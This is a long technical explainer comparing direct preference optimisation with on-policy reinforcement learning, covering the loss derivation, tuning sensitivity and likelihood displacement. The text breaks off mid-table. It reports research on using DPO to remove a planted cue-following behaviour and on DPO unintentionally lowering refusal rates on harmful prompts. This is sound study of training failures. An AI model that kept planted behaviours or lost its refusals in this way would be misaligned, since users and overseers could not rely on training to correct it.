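# Are the failures of direct preference optimisation tuning problems or structural limits? A comparison with on-policy reinforcement learning

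## How DPO and on-policy reinforcement learning train a model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example, called a preference pair, is a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen (the better) and one marked rejected (the worse). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF the model writes answers, a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This kind of reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning that the training answers come from the current version of the model and change as it changes. DPO normally works offline, on pairs collected beforehand that stay fixed throughout training.

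DPO spread because it takes less computing power and less code than on-policy reinforcement learning. *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or one of its variants. Developers also use the two approaches in sequence. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes the official recipe for OLMo 2, an openly released model, as supervised training, then DPO, then two stages of reinforcement learning.

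When a developer uses DPO to remove an unwanted behaviour, the training loss can fall while the behaviour remains. A 2026 technical report, *suppression hierarchy*, trained language models to pick whichever multiple-choice answer a planted cue in the prompt pointed to, then used DPO to try to undo this. The loss fell, but in the report's control experiment the models still followed the cue 96 to 100% of the time. The report attributes this to the structure of DPO. Other researchers, studying other failures, blame badly chosen settings or the preference pairs. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what the DPO loss measures and where DPO and on-policy reinforcement learning each get their training answers.

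### The objective behind both methods

Training on preferences usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given example answers. In the standard RLHF pipeline the SFT model then writes two answers to each prompt and people mark the better one. A reward model learns from those marks. It is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer, and its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. Under that formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

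P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

Reinforcement learning then searches for a model that earns high reward without moving far from a frozen copy of the SFT model, the reference model. For a given prompt, write π(y) for the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_ref(y) for the probability under the reference model. The objective is to maximise

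average reward r(y) over answers drawn from π − β · KL(π, π_ref)

The KL divergence in the second term is the average, over the model's own answers, of log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ). It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers and grows as those probabilities diverge. The constant β sets how strongly the divergence is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the model could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

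### From the objective to the DPO loss

One can write down the best possible model for this objective without running any reinforcement learning. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his course on RLHF, works through the algebra line by line. Both terms of the objective are averages over the model's own answers, so they merge into one average, of r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ). Dividing by β and flipping the sign turns the task into minimising the average of

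log [ π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

The denominator is the reference probability, scaled up for answers with high reward. Its values over all possible answers do not sum to 1, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own total,

Z = sum over all answers y of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

repairs that, and leaves behind a term, −log Z, that π cannot affect. The rest is a KL divergence between π and the rescaled reference. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so the optimum is

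π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

β determines how far a given reward can shift the model away from the reference model's behaviour. Suppose the reference model gives a bad answer 90% of the time and a good answer 10% of the time, and the good answer's reward is higher by 1. The optimal model then gives the good answer 23% of the time at β = 1, 45% at β = 0.5 and 99.96% at β = 0.1. If the good answer were rarer in the reference model, reaching the same percentages would take a larger reward difference or a smaller β.

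The same dependence holds when the preferences are expressed as votes. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows that if a share α of raters prefers the chosen answer, perfect training multiplies the reference model's odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one by (α/(1−α)) to the power 1/β. If three in four raters prefer the chosen answer, its odds are multiplied by 3 at β = 1 and by 59,049 at β = 0.1.

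The formula for π_opt is of little direct use, because Z is a sum over every text the model could write. DPO gets round this by solving the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β · log( π_opt(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · log Z

Z depends on the prompt and not on the answer. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β · log Z enters once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. What is left expresses the probability of a human preference in terms of the optimal model and the reference model alone. Putting the model in training in place of π_opt, and looking for the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable, gives the DPO loss:

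loss = −log σ( β · margin ), averaged over the pairs

margin = log( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) )

The margin is the change in the chosen response's log-probability relative to the reference model, minus the same change for the rejected response. Computing it requires no reward model and no newly generated responses. DPO also has no separate KL penalty term, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the penalty is instead implicit, entering only through the reference model. DPO is equivalent to RLHF under ideal training on true preference rates, but this equivalence can fail in practice.

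The first experiments supported the derivation. In one, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Over 22 training runs, DPO reached higher reward for a given KL divergence than the standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, even when PPO had access to the true reward. On summaries of forum posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written references about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. These experiments measured average quality on models of up to 6 billion parameters. They did not measure how well DPO removes a particular habit that the reference model has firmly acquired.

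### What makes the loss fall

Training starts with the model as an exact copy of the reference model, so both ratios are 1, the margin is 0, and the loss for every pair is −log σ(0) = −log ½ = log 2 ≈ 0.693. As the margin grows, the loss approaches zero but is never negative. A published curve that drops below zero therefore shows some other quantity, or DPO with extra terms.

How strongly a pair pushes on the model follows from the gradient:

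gradient of the loss = −β · w · [ ∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected) ], with w = σ( −β · margin )

Gradient descent steps in the opposite direction, which pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The weight w starts at 0.5. It rises towards 1 for a pair on which the model has moved the wrong way and shrinks as the margin widens. Once β times the margin reaches 5, w is below 0.01 and the pair has almost no further effect, which is called saturation. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a naive version without the weight, the model could degenerate.

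β thus appears in two places. It scales each update, although adaptive optimisers such as RMSprop, which Rafailov and colleagues used, largely cancel a constant factor of that kind. It also sets how wide the margin must grow before w fades, and there it has more influence: at a lower β, training keeps pushing for longer. Lambert puts the practical effect simply. With a large β the model barely moves, and with a small one it is free to drift and can over-optimise. The defaults in the original paper were β = 0.1, a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of one millionth, with β = 0.5 for summarisation.

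The margin is measured relative to the reference model, which helps explain the puzzling result. For example, the reference model might give the chosen response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −40. If training moves them to −55 and −45, the margin rises from 0 to 10, and at β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31. The rejected response is still about 22,000 times as probable as the chosen one, so someone sampling answers would see no difference despite the lower loss.

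Chen and colleagues found that four preference-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one 40 to 42% of the time on one common dataset. They attribute this to the DPO objective, which they show is poorly suited to reversing even mild ranking errors in the reference model. That may be right, but two of the four models, Gemma 7B IT and Llama 2 7B Chat, were trained with RLHF and did no better than the DPO models. Length also distorts the measure, because a longer text has a lower probability whatever its quality. After a correction for length, all four models score 53 or 54%.

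### Where PPO and GRPO get their answers

In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a recent copy of the model writes answers to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each finished answer, and a penalty of β · log( π / π_ref ) on every token (a word or piece of a word) lowers the score where the model has drifted from the reference. A separate value model predicts how much reward to expect from each point in the answer onwards. The advantage of a token is roughly the amount by which the outcome exceeded that prediction. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. PPO also clips the update, so once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the direction indicated by its advantage, moving it further on that batch brings no gain. The updated model then writes new answers, and the process repeats.

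The value model takes up a lot of memory, because it is often as large as the model being trained and PPO must hold it in memory alongside that model and the reference model, as *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) points out. It is also hard to train, because it must make good predictions at every token, while the reward usually arrives only at the last one.

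*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes PPO's value model. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, 64 in that paper, and each answer receives a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result as the advantage of every token in that answer. It keeps PPO's clipped update but moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, with a coefficient of 0.04 in DeepSeek's experiments.

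Suppose a group has eight answers, two right with a reward of 1 and six wrong with a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answers get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, the group yields no gradient apart from the KL term. The same happens when all eight are right, which does no harm, but when all eight are wrong the model learns nothing from the prompts on which it most needs correcting. The paper's remedy is to keep a buffer of samples with non-zero advantages and update the model only when the buffer is full. This saves computation but doesn't produce a right answer to a prompt that the model always gets wrong.

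In practice, on-policy training is only approximately on-policy. The answers come from a slightly older copy of the model, and GRPO weights them by the ratio of new to old probabilities to approximate answers from the current model, as *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) explains. The copy falls further behind with each update made between rounds of sampling. The DeepSeek team made a single update per round, which is about as close to on-policy as the method gets.

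PPO and GRPO can only raise or lower the probability of answers that the model itself generates. A frequent behaviour will appear in those answers, and training can penalise it if the reward detects it and the model sometimes does something better. DPO can raise the probability of a response that the model would never have generated, because the responses in its training data can come from another source. But if the model's own bad answers don't resemble the rejected responses in that data, DPO lowers the probability of the wrong texts and affects the model's bad answers only through generalisation.

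### Two choices that often get merged

A comparison between DPO and PPO changes two things at once. One is the source of the answers, fixed or fresh. The other is the loss, which either compares the two members of a pair or weights each answer by a reward. All four combinations exist:

| | DPO loss on pairs | Reward-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers | standard DPO | rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT) |
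| Fresh answers from the current model | online DPO, D2PO | PPO, GRPO, online RFT |

Online DPO samples new answers from the current model during training and applies the ordinary DPO loss to them. D2PO (discriminator-guided DPO) uses a reward model to label new pairs during training. Lambert presents both as ways to overcome a suspected limit of standard DPO, whose training signal comes from earlier or other models. RFT fits only loosely in the reward column because its reward acts as a filter. It samples answers from the SFT model, keeps those with a correct result and trains on them as in SFT.

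The DeepSeek team used RFT to isolate the effect of where the training answers come from. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems twice, with the same filter and loss, sampling answers from the original SFT model in one run and from the current model in the other. *DeepSeekMath* reports that the two runs performed similarly early on, but that the run with fresh answers pulled clearly ahead later. The team attributes this to the current model hardly differing from the SFT model at first, so that fresh sampling adds little until the two have diverged. This is good evidence that the source of the answers matters by itself. However, the experiment used problems with checkable solutions and a loss other than DPO's, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

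Fixed datasets also differ in which model wrote the responses. In the method Rafailov and colleagues describe, the pairs come from the reference model, so they are on-policy at the start of training and become off-policy as the model changes. Most people prefer to reuse public datasets, whose responses came from some other model. For their dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used pairs from an unidentified large model, and first trained their reference model on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch.

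### Tuning problem, data problem or structural limit

With the two choices apart, the competing explanations of a DPO failure become testable.

A failure is a **tuning problem** if changing the settings (β, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data or the batch size) can fix it with the same loss and the same pairs, without badly damaging the model. The last condition matters because training can move the model too far from the reference model. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate (how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a baseline's) rise together while the model is near the reference, but move in opposite directions once it has gone too far. Tuning failures do occur. According to Lambert, the field needed until about autumn 2023 to find workable settings for DPO, most importantly surprisingly low learning rates.

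A failure is a **data problem** if changing the training data fixes it without changing the DPO loss. The new data might be better-matched pairs from a fixed source, or fresh answers from the current model.

A failure is a **structural limit** if it survives both kinds of change, or if only a different loss cures it.

A single good run at new settings is enough to show that a failure was a tuning problem, but a sweep that finds no improvement rules out only the settings it covered. *Suppression hierarchy* varied β and the number of passes, found almost no improvement, and concluded that the failure was structural. This result is evidence against a tuning problem, at least for those two settings. However, the sweep used the same pairs throughout, so by itself it cannot distinguish a structural limit from a data problem. A run in which PPO succeeds where DPO failed cannot distinguish them either,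 because PPO uses both fresh answers and a different loss.

The same test applies to reinforcement learning. Suppose GRPO stalls on zero-variance groups. If a higher sampling temperature (which makes the model's answers more varied) or more answers per prompt restarts learning, the problem was in the settings. If learning restarts only with different prompts or good answers from outside, the problem was in the data. There is reason to suspect the way GRPO turns rewards into updates only if the model keeps failing when it has varied answers to learn from.

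## The view that DPO fails because it is badly tuned

The first argument that DPO's failures come from poor tuning is based on the method's history. Rafailov and colleagues released DPO in May 2023, but Zephyr-β, the model that made it popular, came out in October. The loss did not change in between. According to Lambert, people spent those five months finding suitable data and low learning rates, which keep each update small.

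*Do we need RL for RLHF?*, a December 2023 post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, gives a DPO learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the default in the original DPO paper. It also discusses an Nvidia comparison in which PPO slightly outperformed DPO on a few chat benchmarks. Nvidia had run DPO at 9 × 10⁻⁶, 18 times the rate given in the post, and this difference alone might explain DPO's lower scores.

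However, Zephyr-β and Tülu 2, a 70-billion-parameter DPO model that followed in November, also used a new preference dataset called UltraFeedback, and Interconnects credits both the data and the settings. Its author helped to train Tülu 2, so he had a stake in the debate. The two models show that the DPO loss can produce a strong chat model, but not how much of the improvement came from the learning rate.

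### How much the settings matter

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, isolated the effect of tuning more cleanly by holding the data fixed. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the same pairs with many combinations of learning rate and β. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst of sixteen combinations differed by about 295 Elo points, which means that the better model should win 84.5% of direct comparisons. DPO's gain over the SFT model was only 176 points. The worst combinations finished below the SFT model, so someone who tried only those would have concluded that DPO makes models worse.

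Practices that look sound can also easily lead to bad settings. A common one is to copy settings that worked elsewhere. When Mahadik and colleagues switched from their main preference dataset to UltraFeedback, the combination that had been best on the first dataset was the worst of the nine they compared, for both the 8-billion-parameter and the 14-billion-parameter model. Tuning on a small model and reusing the settings on larger ones worked no better. In chat quality, the ranking of the nine combinations on the two smallest models correlated negatively with the ranking on each of the three larger ones.

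Another shortcut is to pick the settings with the lowest DPO loss on held-out pairs. The team scored this choice on a scale from 0 (the best combination tried) to 1 (the worst), and it averaged 0.62 for chat quality. On the smallest model it was the worst combination. This is partly because β appears inside the loss, so losses at different values of β aren't directly comparable. But even at a fixed β, the loss ranked learning rates well on some models and backwards on others. A falling loss is therefore poor evidence that a DPO run has sensible settings, just as it is for showing that a behaviour has gone.

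The best settings also depend on the goal. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁷ for chat quality but 2 × 10⁻⁶ for a set of fixed tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. None of the eleven benchmarks measured a third goal, removing an unwanted behaviour, so a setting that scores well on the chat benchmarks could still be a poor one for removal.

The team trained each combination only once, so luck could explain some of the smaller differences, but it is less likely to explain the large spread. Two judge models ranked the combinations almost identically on every model except the smallest. Tuning also does not need a full run per combination, because rankings after about 30% of training already resembled the final ones, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.90.

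### DPO against its own variants

Many researchers have responded to DPO's failures by changing the loss. If the loss is the main problem, the new versions should still beat DPO when all the methods are tuned equally thoroughly. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested this with eight losses on fixed preference pairs. For each loss, they tried at least six values of β, in most cases with three or four learning rates.

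Four of the losses are pairwise, like DPO's, which means they depend only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The other four are pointwise and separately raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's. The table shows the results at each method's best settings. The first column of scores is the share of summaries that a GPT-4o judge preferred to human-written ones. The second is the win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult chat requests, and the third is the average success rate on six sets of mathematics problems.

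| Loss | Type | Summaries, 3B model | ArenaHard, 8B model | Mathematics, 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2% | 19.0% | 32.8% |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4% | 19.1% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6% | 21.5% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2% | 20.9% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6% | 17.3% | 30.8% |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8% | 15.1% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4% | 15.2% | 31.0% |
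| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2% | 13.5% | 30.8% |
| SFT only | – | 35.6% | 2.6% | 24.0% |

Most of the claimed improvements on DPO disappear among the pairwise losses. The paper's introduction claims that no tuned method does better than DPO, which its results don't quite support. ORPO was best overall on the 8-billion-parameter model, and SimPO had the highest ArenaHard score there even though it was tried at only one learning rate. However, these leads are small and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

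ASFT is the study's most striking example of a tuning problem. Its original form has no β, which amounts to fixing β at 1. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added β and tuned it, ASFT's win rate on summaries rose by 43 percentage points. Before that change, anyone comparing the methods could reasonably have concluded that the ASFT loss was broken.

Even after tuning, all four pairwise losses on the 8-billion-parameter model beat all four pointwise ones on every measure. The paper's explanation is that a pointwise loss keeps adjusting the model on pairs it already ranks correctly, which uses up capacity it needs for harder pairs. This remains a hypothesis, supported mainly by experiments on toy networks. If it is right, the form of the loss matters, but DPO already uses the better, pairwise form.

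The best β for DPO in these experiments ranged from 0.003, for chat on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, to 0.1, for mathematics on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The usual default of 0.1 was best in only one of six set-ups. Several research groups have tried to remove the need to guess β. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two such methods. β-DPO adjusts β to the quality of the pairs, and ε-DPO adjusts it for each pair. SimPO has two settings to tune instead of one, and *ξ-DPO* (2026) proposes replacing both with a single value calculated from the data.

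Methods given the same settings are not necessarily equally well tuned. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school-level mathematics problems with DPO and its variants, five times each, all at a learning rate of one millionth and β = 0.1. No variant beat DPO by a statistically significant amount, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 percentage points. But SimPO averages log-probabilities over the length of a response, which makes them much smaller in magnitude, so it needs a larger β. The best β values Gorbatovski and colleagues found for SimPO were between 0.5 and 20. Yet SimPO came first at the same settings in Li's experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model.

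The result for the other variants is also weaker than it sounds. ORPO beat DPO by 4 points, but Li could not count this as significant because the correction for multiple comparisons was so strict. The experiment supports the modest conclusion that changing DPO's loss does not bring large, reliable gains at DPO's usual settings.

### DPO against reinforcement learning

The largest test of DPO against reinforcement learning under comparable tuning is *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), which comes mainly from Google. It covers over 3,500 training runs on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The paper gives the number of algorithms as sixteen in one place and seventeen in another, and its table of win rates has eighteen.

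The team tuned each algorithm with the same computing budget over a grid of three settings. The first two were the learning rate (10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁵) and the weight of the KL penalty (0.05, 0.1 or 0.3). The third was specific to the algorithm, and the team chose it after consulting the methods' inventors. For DPO it was a regularisation weight that the paper calls β (0, 0.1 or 0.5), for a total of 27 combinations.

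The models learned to summarise Reddit posts and to give helpful and harmless replies. The team ran the summarisation experiment twice, once with a reward model and once with a simple rule that rewarded word overlap with a reference summary and penalised length. They picked the best runs by reward and word overlap. A larger Gemma model then compared the best models trained with a reward model against the SFT model on 200 prompts.

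DPO beat the SFT model 69% of the time on both tasks. PPO managed 58% on summaries and 59% on replies. GRPO reached 75% and 68%, and REINFORCE with a baseline, an older and simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, matched DPO's 69% on both. These were DPO's best settings:

| Task and reward | Learning rate | KL weight | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, rule-based reward | 0.1 millionths | 0.05 | 0 |
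| Summaries, reward model | 0.1 millionths | 0.3 | 0 |
| Helpful and harmless replies, reward model | 0.1 millionths | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The β in this table can't be the one in the standard DPO loss, where β = 0 makes the loss log 2 for every pair whatever the model does, so the model would learn nothing. The paper's appendix describes it as a weight for staying close to the SFT model, so the values don't carry over to ordinary DPO code.

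For all nine values in the table, the best learning rate was also the lowest the team tried, so an even lower one might have done better. This supports the tuning view, since DPO finished near the top at settings that may not have been its best.

The benchmark uses 200 prompts, so chance alone can move a win rate by about 6 points either way, and the order of the leading methods means little. The team estimated that the judge was right about 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, they would also shrink real differences, so a model that deserved to win 90% of comparisons would score 66%. The tasks measure average quality, so the benchmark doesn't directly test whether DPO can remove a firmly established habit.

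A more serious limit for this question is that Spangher and colleagues ran DPO online, collecting new preferences during training. They showed that the DPO loss can compete with reinforcement learning when it, too, is trained on fresh answers. This is a good defence of the loss but not of ordinary DPO on fixed pairs, and someone who blames the data for DPO's failures could cite the same result.

### Reinforcement learning baselines are often badly tuned too

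PPO's poor showing in the Google benchmark may, like DPO's early failures, be the result of poor tuning. The third setting in PPO's grid was the sampling temperature, and the grid did not include the clipping range or the value model's learning rate. Spangher and colleagues concede that they might have got better results from a single algorithm by concentrating on it than they did in their broad survey.

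The developers of Starling, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from late 2023, found PPO hard to tune. In a passage that Interconnects reproduces, they report that online reinforcement learning gave strong results once they had found the best settings. Their preliminary DPO experiment showed no significant improvement over the starting model. They suspected this was because that model had already gone through a similar kind of offline training. A simpler possibility is that they had tuned the reinforcement learning far more. Lambert considers β easier to tune in DPO than in online reinforcement learning, which suggests that a quick comparison with little tuning will often favour DPO.

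In Li's experiments on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, one version of GRPO solved 58% of the problems and DPO solved 49%. Another version, CISPO, which clips its updates differently, solved only 5%, down from the model's 31% before any training. Li ran both versions at a single setting, so we can't tell whether CISPO's loss or badly chosen settings caused the drop. It would be as unfair to judge reinforcement learning by that run as to judge DPO by a run at 9 millionths.

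### What a sweep can establish

One setting that works refutes the claim that DPO cannot remove some behaviour, provided the result is not due to chance. If 27 settings all have a true win rate of 60% and a researcher tests each on 200 prompts, the best will typically score about 67% by luck alone. A small improvement found by searching therefore needs to be confirmed with a second run and fresh prompts. Luck is not a plausible explanation when a behaviour goes from occurring nearly always to nearly never.

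A sweep that finds nothing is harder to interpret, and how informative it is depends on how the researcher ran it. Mahadik and colleagues advise extending the range if the best value lies at its edge, before treating that value as the optimum. They had to apply this advice to their own results, because the best β on their main dataset was the lowest they tried at every model size. Gorbatovski and colleagues have the same problem with the learning rate, since DPO's best rate was the highest in the grid for two of their set-ups and the lowest for two others.

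Varying one setting at a time can also miss a good combination. *Pre-DPO* (2025) describes a two-stage search that first compares seven values of β at one learning rate, then tries other learning rates for the two best results. This takes fewer runs than testing every combination and treats DPO and SimPO alike. But if a low β works well only at a lower learning rate than the first stage uses, the search will discard it before testing it at that rate. Searching the two settings together avoids this. Mahadik and colleagues also recommend a joint search, though their reason is that the best combination can change with the model and the preference dataset.

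A defender of DPO can answer any failed sweep by proposing one more setting, and if that reply is always allowed, no experiment can count against the tuning view. A reasonable way to limit the reply is to extend the sweep until the model barely changes at one end and breaks down at the other. If the unwanted behaviour persists at every setting tried in between, and the learning rate and β have been varied together, more extreme settings are unlikely to help. The defender could then only propose a finer search between the settings already tried, and would need some reason to expect a narrow range of good settings there. The claim in *Suppression hierarchy* that DPO's failure on planted behaviours is structural needs a sweep of this kind to support it.

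## How DPO can make good answers less likely

Whatever the settings, the DPO loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected responses. This margin can grow while both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster. Because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1, the probability these two lose goes to answers that nobody has labelled, some of which may be bad.

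Suppose someone asks a model whether it agrees that the end justifies any means, and the model can answer only "Yes", "No" or "Never". In the preference pair, "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, because the rater found "Never" too blunt. "Yes", the bad answer, isn't in the pair. The table shows two ways training could raise the margin from 0 to 1, with the loss calculated at β = 0.1.

| | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes (unlabelled) | Margin | DPO loss |
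|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 0 | 0.693 |
| Intended result | 77.8% | 14.3% | 7.9% | 1 | 0.644 |
| Unintended result | 9.7% | 1.8% | 88.5% | 1 | 0.644 |

A developer who watched only the loss or the margin could not tell the last two rows apart, even though the model in one of them gives the bad answer almost nine times in ten.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". It is benign when the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. The fall is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses towards zero. The fall can also start late. In a training run plotted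 in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the chosen response's probability rose slowly at first and then fell, while the rejected response's probability fell throughout.

### Why similar answers fall together

The loss allows displacement but doesn't cause it on its own. A hypothetical model might store a separate score for each answer and turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. A DPO update would then raise the score of "No", lower the score of "Never" by the same amount and leave "Yes" alone, so the probability of "No" could only go up. Moving the two scores by half a point each gives exactly the intended result in the table.

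Real language models share their parameters between answers. The model turns the prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden vector, and scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the hidden vector and the token's own vector. Changing the hidden vector therefore changes every score. DPO pushes the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

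A simplified example replaces each vector with a single number on a scale from disagreement to agreement: −3 for "Never", −2 for "No" and +2 for "Yes". The number for the chosen answer, "No", minus the number for the rejected answer, "Never", is +1, so DPO raises the hidden number. If it rises by 1, the score of "Never" falls by 3, the score of "No" falls by 2 and the score of "Yes" rises by 2. The unintended result in the table occurs because "No" is milder than "Never", so moving from "Never" towards "No" also moves towards "Yes".

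Razin and colleagues prove a general version for one-token responses. The more closely the vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens align, the harder training pushes down the chosen token's probability. The tokens that gain the most probability are those whose vectors point in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. They also prove that the chosen token cannot lose probability if the hidden vector is frozen, which confirms that the shared part of the model is responsible. Their proofs treat hidden vectors as numbers that training can adjust freely, but in a real model a network computes them.

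Razin and colleagues then trained small models on one prompt at a time. When OLMo 1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" dropped from 98% to 39%, and "No", "Never" and "Maybe" became more likely. A larger drop could be harmless. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 99% to 3%, but the lost probability went to other spellings such as "yes".

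These are the largest drops between any two moments of training, averaged over several prompts, and the paper's appendix shows that the worst were temporary. In OLMo 1B, "Yes" was among the three tokens that gained the most probability in every run after 5 updates. After 25 updates it was not in the top three in any run, and most of the probability had moved to variants of "no". For the Llama 3 8B pair of "Sure" and "Yes", "Sure" ended the 100 updates far above its starting probability in most runs. The experiment shows that DPO can push a model towards the opposite of the chosen answer, but in these cases further training on the same pair reversed the damage.

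With longer responses, similarity depends on the hidden vectors at every position. Razin and colleagues add up the hidden vectors over all the tokens of the chosen response to get H⁺, do the same for the rejected response to get H⁻, and define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. To test the measure, the researchers sorted two public preference datasets by score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and trained a fresh copy of the model on each group. On UltraFeedback, the chosen responses became more likely in the groups with low scores and less likely in those with high scores, with larger falls at higher scores. The number of edits separating the two texts, a simpler measure proposed in earlier work, didn't predict the fall.

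The score also rises when the rejected response is longer than the chosen one, because nearly all the products between hidden vectors are positive and a longer response contributes more of them. Preference datasets whose rejected responses tend to be longer may therefore be especially prone to displacement, even if the two responses in each pair read quite differently.

The score predicts how far the chosen response's probability will fall, but not which answers will become more likely. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) partly addresses this with an experiment in which a single update on one pair made the chosen response and others with a similar meaning more likely, and hardly affected an unrelated response. The paper suggests that this spillover could contribute to displacement. The spillover would also explain why displacement is often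 harmless, since near-copies of a good answer are usually good too.

### Training that was meant to increase refusals

Razin and colleagues tested whether displacement matters for safety by training two chat models to refuse harmful requests. They took 435 unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, had each model write two answers to every prompt, and used a judge model to label each answer as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to non-refusals, and used a reward model to choose between answers with the same label. They trained on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

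DPO made both models less safe. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B IT. Both models also refused less often on the test prompts. The training had no competing goal, such as helpfulness, that could explain the drop.

The cause was training pairs in which both responses were refusals or both were harmful answers. Both models already refused most of the requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts the chosen and rejected responses were both refusals. These pairs trained the models to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never", and made refusals in general less likely. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of harmful answers.

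The models wrote the responses themselves, so the failure did not come from a mismatch between the model and someone else's data. Razin and colleagues tried five learning rates and kept the largest one at which the loss ended lower than it had started. This was 5 × 10⁻⁶, five times the default in the original DPO paper. They kept β at 0.1. The refusal figures therefore come from unusually aggressive training, and a lower learning rate might have done less harm. But displacement doesn't need a high learning rate, because the tests on single tokens and on groups of 512 pairs gave similar results at rates between 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 5 × 10⁻⁷.

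### Pushing down an answer the model would rarely give

A different mechanism operates even when the two responses have little in common. It comes from the softmax and the part of the DPO gradient that lowers the rejected response's probability. Ren (2025) calls it the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a thesis that draws on earlier work with Danica Sutherland.

Lowering the log-probability of one answer by gradient descent changes the scores of all the others. The rejected answer's score falls in proportion to 1 minus its probability. Each other answer's score rises in proportion to its own probability, so the most likely of them rises the most. The table shows this for two cases, each with a single update of size 1.

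| | Favourite | Second answer | Third answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
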